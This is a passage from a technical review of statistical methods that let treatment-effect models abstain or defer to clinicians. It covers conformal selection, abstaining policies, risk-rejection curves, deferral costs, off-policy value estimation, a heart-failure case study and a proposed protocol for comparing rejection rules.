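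The test doesn't show that the new score ranks patients better than ensemble disagreement. According to the paper's appendix, the calibration labels for the ensemble and interval scores came from the raw gaps. Under those labels, far more patients count as unreliable (first row of the table above), which raises the p-values and reduces the number of patients selected. A fairer test would use the same denoised labels for every score and include a propensity rule, which these comparisons lacked.

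The choice of ρ also makes the error control look more dependable than it would be in a clinic. Lu and colleagues chose the value that selected the most reliable patients without letting the actual false discovery rate rise much above its target. They could check that rate only because they knew the simulated effects. For real data, they suggest fixing a cautious value in advance or checking how stable the labels are.

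On the semi-synthetic IHDP data, they set the tolerance at the median true error in the calibration set, which again requires knowing the true treatment effects. They report that denoising selected more children than the other scores did, while the false discovery rate stayed near or below its target. But they had to divide the 747 children among four sets, which left few for calibration. The noise in IHDP is also equal across children, so the data barely test how the method handles uneven noise, which they designed it for.

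They found the same pattern on three simulated versions of NLSM, a benchmark based on a study of American school pupils. On NSW, a real job-training dataset, they could describe the people selected but couldn't measure how many of the selected estimates were wrong, because nobody knows the true effects.

The method failed in one of Lu and colleagues' simulations. With three treatments, the false discovery rate stayed close to its target, but with five it rose above the target across a wide range of α, even with little noise subtraction. They attribute this to poorer overlap with five treatments, because dividing by a low treatment probability makes the stand-ins very noisy.

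This method can also select patients who wouldn't benefit from treatment, because it selects for accurate estimates. If the model correctly estimates a patient's effect as zero, the method should select her even though she has no reason to take the drug. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (Liu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) instead uses conformal selection to find patients who are likely to benefit.

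### Policies that abstain when the effect is small

A treatment policy can also learn when to abstain without first estimating anyone's effect. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by the average outcome it produces, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. If the policy abstains on a patient, its score for that patient is the average of her two potential outcomes plus a fixed bonus p. That average is the expected outcome of choosing her treatment by coin toss.

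The best policy for a patient follows from comparing the two rewards. Choosing the better treatment earns |τ(x)|/2 more than the average of the two outcomes, and abstaining earns p more. Abstaining is therefore better when

|τ(x)| < 2p

Suppose p is 0.05 and 60% of patients like this one recover with the drug. If 54% recover without it, abstaining earns 0.57 + 0.05 = 0.62, more than the drug's 0.60. If only 40% recover without it, abstaining earns 0.55 and the policy should recommend the drug. The paper's informal explanation puts the cut-off at p, but the definition of the reward gives 2p. One of the paper's algorithms is consistent with 2p, because it sets the bonus to half of the smallest possible effect.

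The rule rejects patients whose treatment effects are small, whether or not they resemble anyone in the records. If the drug strongly harms kidney patients, the ideal policy makes a prediction for them, even though the clinic has treated only one such patient.

Sawarni and colleagues learn the policy from data in two stages. They use half of the records to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all others that do nearly as well. They turn each of these others into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the highest-valued policy, then use the other half of the records to choose among these abstaining policies.

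Disagreement can reflect a lack of data, but abstaining on people who are missing from the records doesn't raise a policy's estimated value in the second stage. At the clinic that has only treated people over 60, "treat everyone", "treat everyone over 40" and "treat everyone over 40 and abstain on the rest" all have the same estimated value, because no record involves anyone under 40.

The guarantee limits regret, the gap between the learned policy's value and that of the best non-abstaining policy in the same class. With known propensity scores, regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

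(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²)

where n is the number of records, d measures the complexity of the policy class, and all propensity scores lie between κ and 1 − κ. The limit falls roughly as 1/n, whereas without a bonus it falls as 1/√n. A hundred times more data would therefore cut the limit by a factor of almost 100, instead of 10.

When the analyst has to estimate the propensity scores, the fast rate still holds if the outcome and propensity models improve quickly enough. Lowering κ from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the limit 25 times larger, so the guarantee is weakest for data with poor overlap. It also assumes no hidden confounding.

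Part of the faster rate comes from how Sawarni and colleagues define regret. The learned policy's value includes bonuses for abstaining, which the comparison policy can't receive. When the effect is smaller than 2p, abstaining therefore has a higher value than either treatment. A doctor choosing between the same two treatments couldn't achieve that value, so the bonus must represent something other than the treatments' outcomes, such as the value of avoiding a commitment.

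One reason to abstain is that outcomes may change after the clinic collects its data. Sawarni and colleagues show that if the distribution of outcomes may move by up to a distance α, the most cautious policy maximizes value with a bonus of α/2. By the 2p rule, this policy should abstain on effects smaller than α. The result applies to changes in how patients respond to treatment, not to covariate shift.

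The most practical version replaces each abstention with the clinic's current treatment rule. It tries several bonuses and adopts a new policy only if there is high confidence, based on held-out data, that the policy improves on current practice. With five bonuses and a 5% error limit, a policy must beat current practice by 2.33 standard errors, rather than the 1.64 needed for a single test. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of wrongly adopted policies stayed at or below 5%. A simpler method that tested only the best-looking policy did better with 500 records or fewer, but the abstaining method found improvements more often than the others with 1,000 or more.

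This guarantee covers the average outcome. A policy can improve on current practice overall and still do worse for a small group.

### A limit on rejections and a charge for them

An analyst can also cap the share of patients the model may reject, which suits a clinic with few experts. *Treatment Responder Classification with Abstention* (2026) does this with a method called TRECA. TRECA classifies people as responders, who do better with the treatment than without it, or non-responders, and learns the classification and the rejection rule together.

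TRECA uses a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose the average chance of misclassifying a patient is 20%, and the average among the riskiest tenth is 45%. Rejecting that tenth lowers the average for the remaining patients to (0.20 − 0.1 × 0.45)/0.9, or about 17%. The paper proves that the learned rule has low regret under fairly weak conditions on the outcome and propensity models.

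Identifying responders requires more assumptions than estimating a CATE, because responder status depends on both of a patient's potential outcomes. If 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it, anywhere from 20% to 60% could be responders. *Classifying Treatment Responders Under Causal Effect Monotonicity* (Kallus, 2019) assumes monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. The chance that a patient is a responder then equals the CATE, which is 20% in this example. TRECA assumes monotonicity too, along with no hidden confounding, and its paper extends the method to cases where either assumption may fail.

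Under monotonicity, rejecting the patients who are hardest to classify can be a poor way to choose treatments. If both kinds of misclassification count equally, the hardest patient to classify has a 50% chance of being a responder. The drug raises her chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so she should almost certainly take it. A patient with a 2% chance of being a responder is easy to classify as a non-responder. The 2p rule with p = 0.05 would instead recommend the drug to the first patient and abstain on the second.

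Economists face a similar problem when they combine evidence from several places. In *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind*, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano (2025) divide people into many types by personal characteristics and location. They look for a simple model f(x) that summarizes the effects for most types, and they set the other types aside for further study. For each type, the loss is the squared error (f(x) − τ(x))² if the model predicts and a penalty c(x) if it abstains, much as in Chow's rule, but they choose the model and the set of rejected types together.

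Choosing what to predict and when to abstain jointly matters because a type that doesn't fit can make the predictions for the rest less accurate. Suppose three equally common types have effects of 10, 10 and −20, and the model can predict only one number. If it has to predict for everyone, the best number is 0 and the average squared error is 200. If each abstention counts as a loss of 50, the model can predict 10 for the first two types and abstain on the third, for an average loss of about 17.

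Like Lu and colleagues, Breza and colleagues subtract estimated noise from a squared error. Lu and colleagues use each corrected error to label its type as reliable or unreliable, but Breza and colleagues add up the corrected errors to compare whole models, so noise in individual types partly cancels.

They guarantee that the loss approaches that of the best model and rejection rule in the chosen classes at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the sample size. The guarantee requires unbiased effect estimates for every type and limits on the complexity of the model and the rejection rule. It doesn't limit the error for any particular type.

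The method was applied to a randomised anti-poverty programme in six countries, with 796 types. It produces a tree with eleven groups and abstains on about 15% of the observations. Predicted effects range from about zero to 48% of the control group's standard deviation, and several groups include people from more than one country. Without abstention, the tree mostly splits by country and creates several small groups with extreme predictions.

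One method bases the penalty for abstaining on how accurate a prediction would be after a follow-up experiment of a given size. Each rejection then comes with an estimate of how much new data would make abstaining worthwhile. This suits a research programme better than a clinic, where the patient needs a decision now.

### People outside the training data

All of these guarantees concern people whom the past data represent. If new patients have a different mix of covariates, the analyst can sometimes reweight the past ones. The weight is the density ratio w(x), which is how common x is among new patients divided by how common it is among past ones. Lu and colleagues use it in a weighted version of the p-value:

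p = (w(new patient) + total weight of unreliable calibration patients with the same or a lower score) / (w(new patient) + total weight of all calibration patients)

Lu and colleagues tested this by shifting, stretching and rotating the distribution of simulated covariates while keeping the outcome's distribution given the covariates the same. They report that the false discovery rate remained stable and that their score still outperformed the others. But even if all labels are correct, the weighted version has no finite-sample guarantee, because weighted p-values can depend on each other in ways that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof doesn't allow. They point to weighted conformalized selection, which handles this dependence, but they didn't use it.

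The simulated shifts were also easier to handle than a real shift would be. The simulated past and new patients occupied the same bounded region, so every kind of new patient had some past counterparts. Lu and colleagues calculated the density ratios from the known distributions, whereas a clinic would have to estimate them.

For the man of 25 at the clinic for over-60s, the density ratio divides by the density of similar past patients, which is zero. No weighting of patients over 60 can show how far off the model is at 25. As that density approaches zero, his weight grows without limit and his p-value approaches 1, so the exact formula would reject him. But analysts often cap the weights to keep the results stable, which removes this protection. With the cap of 20 used in the shift tests and 99 calibration patients who each have a weight of 1, a capped patient's p-value can be as low as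 20/119, or 0.17. With 1,999 such calibration patients, it can be as low as 0.01, and the procedure may select him.

Before applying any guarantee, a clinic should check whether its records contain patients similar to the new patient in both arms. It can score the new patient's similarity to the patients in each arm and refer the new patient to an expert if the lower score is below a threshold. The analyst must set the threshold without using the calibration outcomes and apply the same check to the calibration patients. Otherwise, the patients who pass would not be comparable with the calibration set.

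Some patients will pass with very little support. Suppose one calibration patient has a weight of 20 and 98 others have a weight of 0.1 each. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 2. The density ratio exists for everyone, but the clinic would be judging its error rate mostly from one patient's outcome.

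## How rejection methods could be compared more fairly, and on real patients

Researchers have mostly tested rejection rules that they designed themselves, each choosing their own model, rejection rate and error measure. These choices can change which rule performs best. Testing the rules on real patients is even harder, because nobody knows the patients' true treatment effects.

### The risk-rejection curve

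To draw a risk-rejection curve, a tester ranks patients by rejection score, rejects them one at a time from the highest score down, and records the average error among those who remain. Many papers plot the same curve against coverage, the share of patients for whom the model answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the error on the vertical axis, called selective risk, as

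E[ℓ(f(X), Y) g(X)] / E[g(X)]

where ℓ is the loss and g(x) is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it rejects, as in Chow's rule.

Suppose a model's estimates for five patients are off by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 mmHg. The oracle is an imaginary rule that rejects patients in order of their true errors, largest first. The table compares the oracle with random rejection and with a rule that rejects the patients with errors of 3, 6, 2 and 0, in that order. Each entry is the mean squared error among the remaining patients.

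| Patients rejected | Random (on average) | Rule | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The average in the last row is the area under the curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

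An area of 4.7 is hard to interpret by itself, because a more accurate model or an easier dataset would lower it under any rule. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a proposal by Vazhentsev and colleagues to rescale the area by where it falls between the areas for random rejection and the oracle. In this example, the rule achieves 77% of the oracle's improvement over random rejection.

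### What the area hides

The area weights all rejection rates equally, but a clinic whose doctors can review 20% of cases would not benefit from a rule that works well only when it rejects 80%. Suppose a model makes 10 wrong recommendations among 100 patients. Rule K ranks nine of the errors as the most doubtful cases and the tenth as the safest. Rule L ranks all ten errors between the 61st and 70th safest.

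| Patients rejected | Errors left by K | Errors left by L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 |

Almost any clinic would prefer K, because L removes no errors until the model has rejected 30% of patients. But L has the better area, 0.044 against K's 0.057, because K's one remaining error gives an error rate of 10% when the model answers for only ten patients, and 100% when it answers for only one.

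*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes the area as a weighted sum of errors. With 100 patients, an error on the patient ranked safest has about seven times the weight of an error on the patient ranked halfway, and more than 500 times the weight of an error on the first patient to be rejected.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the number of errors among accepted patients by the number of all patients, instead of by the number accepted. The area under the resulting curve is 0.015 for K and 0.036 for L, so K does better on this measure. They compared 13 confidence scores on six classification datasets, and the new measure changed which scores were in the top three on five of the datasets. On one dataset, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had scored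 better on the usual area because its competitor made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Traub and colleagues also warn that the problem may be worse when errors vary in size, as they do for treatment effects. One very large error on a patient ranked as safe could then determine the result.

The new area also can't show at which rejection rates a rule does well. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when two scores rank the answers of the same classifier, the new area always puts the scores in the same order as a simpler measure, the chance that a wrong answer looks more doubtful than a right one. In one of its comparisons, one score did better over the whole curve, but the other was 8.2 percentage points better at the 10% operating point. Neither difference was conclusive. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also notes that a policy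 can have a good area but do worse at the coverage a clinic actually uses. Testers should therefore report errors at a few realistic rejection rates and use an area only as a supplement, perhaps restricted to the range of rejection rates that clinics can accept.

### Separating the score, the estimator and the threshold

The area also combines the quality of the score with that of the estimator. On shifted IHDP, for example, much of DUE's advantage came from better estimates. Subtracting the oracle's area doesn't fully separate the two. Traub and colleagues report that the difference still depends on the model's accuracy.

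A tester can isolate the effect of the rejection score by fixing one set of estimates and using each rule to rank the same patients. The score can come from a different model than the estimates do. For instance, the tester could use the variance from BART to decide which of a neural network's estimates to withhold.

When a method learns to predict and reject together, its rejection rule can't be tested separately from its estimator, so testers can only compare it with other methods as a complete system. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains a network this way, so that it specialises in the inputs it accepts. TRECA and the abstaining policies of Sawarni and colleagues also learn both parts together. Testers should give each competing rule a well-tuned estimator too.

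The threshold should be tested separately from the ranking, because a rule can rank patients well and still reject far too many. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, use unlabelled data to set the threshold for a chosen rejection rate, and their method controls that rate for any data distribution. A clinic could do the same with its recent patients, and should reject about the intended share of future patients if they resemble the recent ones.

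Some clinics may want to limit the error rate instead. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the average gap between the target error rate and the actual rate. If a clinic aims for error rates of 5%, 10% and 15% and gets 9%, 12% and 15%, the average gap is 2 percentage points. For treatment effects, a tester can calculate this gap directly only in simulations.

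### Deferral costs can reverse a ranking

To compare rules that reject different shares of patients, a tester has to assign a penalty to both errors and rejections. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes this set-up and two others.

Suppose, among 100 patients, rule A rejects 10 and leaves 9 errors among the rest, while rule B rejects 30 and leaves 3. If each error carries a penalty of 1 and each rejection a penalty of c, the total penalty is 9 + 10c for A and 3 + 30c for B.

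| Cost per deferral | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 15 |

B is better if deferral carries no penalty, but A is better once the penalty exceeds 0.3 per deferred case. The expert's mistakes may account for most of this penalty. If the expert errs on 40% of deferred cases, A is better. If the error rate is 20%, B is better unless the expert's time adds another 0.15 per case, which raises the penalty to 0.35.

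If method B rejects every patient that method A rejects and 20 more, the choice between them depends only on those 20. Suppose the model is wrong about 6 of them (30%). Deferring them to an expert then helps only if the expert is wrong about fewer than 6. The expert's average error rate over all deferred patients can be misleading here, because two experts who each make 9 errors on B's 30 deferred patients can make different numbers of errors on those 20.

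| | Errors on the 10 deferred by both rules | Errors on the other 20 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Second expert | 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The first expert favours B and the second favours A, although both have the same average error. Testers therefore need to know how accurate experts are for different kinds of patients.

A cost-reject curve can also show the effect of costs. *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (2024) describes this curve as covering weighted combinations of the rejection rate and the error rate. A reader can use it to look up the result for the costs at their own clinic.

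Errors can have different costs too. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, assign a separate cost L to an error on each question in a test of language models. A correct answer earns 1, and refusing an answerable question costs C. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the model should answer when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With C = 2, the model needs to be 50% sure before answering if the penalty for an error is 5, and about 86% sure if it is 20. Half of the benchmark's questions call for a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini had the higher overall score, 0.82 against 0.73. It refused 92% of the questions that called for refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. Language models set the penalties by comparing the consequences of errors, so the exact scores depend on those judgements. In a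 treatment test, the penalty for a wrong recommendation could simply be the benefit the patient loses, in mmHg.

### Estimating the value of a policy from records

On real patients, a tester can't calculate the error of each estimate but can estimate how well patients would do on average if doctors followed the model. This average is the policy value. Gutman and colleagues extend it to models that defer:

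value = (share answered) × (average outcome under the recommendations) + (share deferred) × (average recorded outcome)

The second part assumes that doctors would treat deferred patients as they did in the past, so it includes the doctors' mistakes. The tester can take this part directly from the records, but has to estimate the first part because many patients didn't receive the treatment that the model recommends.

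One method, inverse propensity weighting, uses only the patients who did receive it. Each has a weight of 1 divided by the probability of that treatment, so that patients who received an unusual treatment stand in for similar patients who didn't. A doubly robust estimate starts instead from a model's predicted outcomes under the recommendations, then uses the weighted patients to correct the predictions:

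average prediction + Σ w (y − ŷ) / Σ w

where w is the weight, y the recorded outcome and ŷ the prediction. Here are four patients for whom the model answers. Outcomes are falls in blood pressure in mmHg.

| Recommended | Received | Probability of the recommended treatment | Recorded fall | Predicted fall if the doctor follows the recommendation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Drug | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
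| Drug | None | 0.4 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| None | None | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Drug | Drug | 0.25 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

The average prediction is 7.75 and the weighted correction is −0.93, so the doubly robust estimate is 6.82. Weighting alone gives 7.5. If the model makes predictions for 80% of patients and the deferred 20% had an average fall of 5, the value of the whole policy is 0.8 × 6.82 + 0.2 × 5, or about 6.5 mmHg.

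The tester should use patients whose data were not used in training, because a policy looks better than it is on the data it was fitted to. The model that supplies ŷ should also differ from the one that makes the recommendations. Otherwise the same error can lead to a bad recommendation and make it look good.

### Why these estimates fail where overlap is poor

If the last patient in the table had a propensity score of 0.02, like a kidney patient's, her weight would be 50, or 94% of the total weight. The estimated value of the policy would then depend almost entirely on how she responded.

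When two rejection rules use the same estimates, any patient whom both accept or both defer adds the same amount to each policy's value. A patient whom only one rule defers affects the comparison only if the doctor would have chosen a different treatment from the one the model recommends. Where overlap is poor, very few patients in the records received the treatment that doctors avoid, so the comparison depends most on patients about whom the records contain the least evidence.

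A tester might try to measure errors directly with the doubly robust stand-ins from the section on error guarantees. *An in-depth benchmark study of the CATE estimation problem* (2022) examines the mean squared gap between estimates and stand-ins as a way to choose between effect models. The gap includes a lot of noise, but the noise is the same for every model tested on the same patients, so it doesn't affect which model has the smallest gap.

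Noise in the stand-ins affects a comparison of rejection rules because each rule keeps different patients. Suppose all estimates in the clinic's 1,000 records are exactly right. With outcome noise of 10 mmHg, the mean squared gap between the estimates and the stand-ins is still about 645 across all patients. Without the 50 kidney patients, whose stand-ins are extremely noisy, it is about 410. Rejecting them would appear to remove more than a third of the error, even though the estimates had none. This measure therefore favours rules based on the propensity score.

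Comparing averages avoids this bias. Gutman and colleagues group patients by predicted effect and compare each group's average prediction with a doubly robust estimate of its average effect. A tester could group patients by rejection score instead. If the score works, the discrepancies should be larger in the groups with higher scores. But a standard error of 1.5 mmHg would require a group of about 2,270 kidney patients, compared with about 180 patients with a propensity score of 0.5. Averages can also hide errors, because an overestimate for one patient cancels an underestimate for another.

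### The heart-failure study

Gutman and colleagues applied their framework to patients with acute heart failure who developed a kidney injury in hospital. Before anyone fits a model, the framework requires a single decision at a definite time, few treatment options, no clear guideline and an outcome that doctors consider meaningful. If the data can't meet the requirements, the researchers should redefine the question or stop.

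Next, they fit a propensity model and estimate effects for patients with adequate overlap. The system defers patients whose propensity score is outside the cut-offs and those whose effect interval contains zero. Finally, they compare the policy's value with current practice and with simple alternatives, such as giving everyone the same treatment.

The data came from a university medical centre and covered 2004 to 2015. Of 12,027 hospital visits, 2,157 met the criteria, and the researchers kept 530 of these for the test. The decision was between reducing the dose of diuretics and maintaining or increasing it. The outcome was how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, returned towards its level at admission within a week. A full return counted as 100% and no change as 0%.

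Together, the propensity cut-offs and the uncertainty rule deferred 208 of the 530 test patients, or 39%. (The paper gives the number of patients within the cut-offs as 461 in one place and 481 in another.)

The main results use only the propensity cut-offs. These are some of the doubly robust estimates.

| Policy | Average return towards baseline |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 45.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 40.9% |
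| Reduce the dose for everyone | 37.6% |
| Average of several models | 35.2% |
| Follow the models only if all agree, otherwise defer | 33.9% |
| Current practice | 22.1% |
| BART | 20.2% |
| Maintain or increase the dose for everyone | 13.4% |

Gutman and colleagues repeated the comparison on 10,000 random resamples of the test patients. The ridge regression policy beat current practice in 9,972 of them and the XGBoost policy in 9,850. This is encouraging, but these two policies stand out partly because they scored best among about a dozen on the same test patients. The ridge regression estimate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across resamples, so luck could account for part of its lead. The doubly robust estimates also used outcomes predicted by XGBoost, which could favour the XGBoost policy.

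Much of the benefit may not come from personalised advice. Reducing everyone's dose did nearly as well as the best models. XGBoost beat that policy in only 6,339 of the resamples, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference isn't statistically significant. They argue that a personalised policy may still be better for the heart. On readmissions for heart failure within 30 days, XGBoost did better than current practice, while ridge regression and reducing everyone's dose did worse. Some patients may have died within the 30 days, which could distort these results.

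The study provides little evidence about deferral itself. Policies with the same propensity cut-offs ranged from 20.2% to 45.8%, so the choice of estimator mattered a great deal. Deferring whenever the models disagreed did no better than averaging them. The paper shows results for the full deferral rule as plots. A higher or lower value under that rule would be hard to interpret, because if the model is better than the doctors on average, deferring more patients can lower the value even when the rule picks the right ones.

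Gutman and colleagues also checked their methods on simulated outcomes. The doubly robust estimates were close to the true policy values. Weighting alone rated one policy above the best possible policy, although that policy's true value was well below the best. This supports using doubly robust estimates, but the simulation had no hidden confounding and excluded patients with poor overlap, so it didn't test the cases that rejection rules are meant to catch.

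### Randomised trials

Randomised trials are a good test bed for rejection rules because chance decides who gets the drug, so the propensity score is known and there is no hidden confounding. With even randomisation, the score is 0.5 for every patient, including kidney patients.

A tester could split a trial in half and remove the treated kidney patients from the training half. The model would then lack overlap for this group, as it would with ordinary records, but the tester could still estimate the group's average effect from the test half. With 100 kidney patients per arm and noise with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the standard error of that estimate is 1.4 mmHg. This is precise enough to detect the error if the model predicts that the drug lowers their blood pressure by 8 mmHg when it actually raises it by 5 mmHg.

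A fair comparison of rejection methods depends on the measure of success. *An in-depth benchmark study of the CATE estimation problem* describes the uplift curve, the most common measure in its field, which shows whether the patients with the highest predicted effects benefit most. The curve depends only on how patients are ranked, so adding 5 mmHg to every estimate would leave it unchanged, even though many recommendations would change. Policy value avoids this flaw because it depends on the recommendations themselves.

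Trial records don't show what happens when a model defers to a doctor, because trials assign treatments at random. Researchers could find out by asking doctors, before randomisation, which treatment they would choose. About half of the patients would then receive the doctor's choice, and their outcomes would show how well deferral works. Trials may also exclude the unusual patients whom a rule should reject. If so, a good result wouldn't show that the rule can recognise them.

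### A trial of deferral itself

Estimating a policy's value from old records requires assuming that doctors follow every recommendation and treat deferred patients as they always have. But doctors may ignore a recommendation, or become more cautious when the system declines to give one. Gutman and colleagues therefore say the ultimate test of such systems is a clinical trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without recommendations.

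Such a trial would test the whole system, so a benefit could come from the recommendations alone. To measure the effect of deferral, researchers would need another arm in which the model gives recommendations for everyone. An ethics committee might object to showing doctors advice that the designers consider unreliable. Researchers could more safely record the withheld recommendations without showing them and count how often doctors choose differently, but this wouldn't show how those patients would have done under the model's advice.

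The trial would also have to be large. In the heart-failure data, the outcome has a standard deviation of about 150 percentage points. A trial would need about 880 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, which is roughly what the study estimated between the best policies and current practice. Two rejection rules would probably differ by much less, because they treat most patients the same way. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 14,000 patients per arm. Researchers can therefore use field trials to test whether a system helps, but they will have to rely mainly on simulations and existing trial data to choose between similar rejection rules.

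### A protocol for comparing rules

The following protocol would avoid most of these problems, including the unequal rejection rates and hidden covariate of the 2020 tests.

1. Train one base model and fix its estimates before applying any rule. Repeat everything with a second base model of a different type, to check that the ranking of the rules doesn't depend on the first. Compare methods that learn to predict and reject together separately, as complete systems.

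2. Include simple rules as well as new ones. The list should contain random rejection, the oracle, the propensity score, similarity to past patients in each arm, epistemic variance, the chance of a wrong sign, a bound on hidden confounding, a conformal score and a combined rule like Gutman's. Without the simple rules, a tester can't tell whether a complicated method is worth the effort.

3. Test each kind of failure separately, on semi-synthetic data with known effects. The table uses diabetes as an example.

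| Test | Change to the training data | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in x | Remove all patients with diabetes | Diabetes stays among the inputs, and the outcome formula doesn't change |
| Lack of overlap | Remove only the treated patients with diabetes | Same as above |
| Hidden confounding | Hide a covariate that affects both treatment and outcome | The mix of patients is the same in training and testing |

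A control test with none of these changes would show how much a rule gains just by finding small groups. The tester should also vary the outcome noise between patients, because equal noise hides the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty.

4. Reject exactly the same number of test patients under every rule, for example 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and break ties at random. Report the root PEHE, the share of wrong recommendations and the average benefit lost in mmHg. If the tester reports an area, it should cover only this range.

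5. Test the thresholds separately. Fix each one before looking at the test outcomes, using only training data and unlabelled patients. Then report how many test patients the rule rejects and how far its error is from the target.

6. Compare the rules within each simulated dataset before averaging, and report how often each rule wins as well as the average difference. Pooling the scores can give a different answer, because a variance of 4 may be high in one dataset and low in another. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns of the same problem when researchers pool predictions from separately calibrated models.

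7. Include the expert's errors and a fee for each deferral in the total cost, and show the result for a range of fees. Use at least three simulated experts: one who repeats the treatment choices in the data, one who errs equally often on all patients, and one who can see the hidden covariate. Report results separately for groups with few records.

8. Repeat the comparison on data from a randomised trial, with the rules and thresholds fixed in advance. Use policy value as the main measure, and report how many patients only one of the rules defers. If two rules differ on 20 patients, the trial can't show which is better, however many thousands took part.
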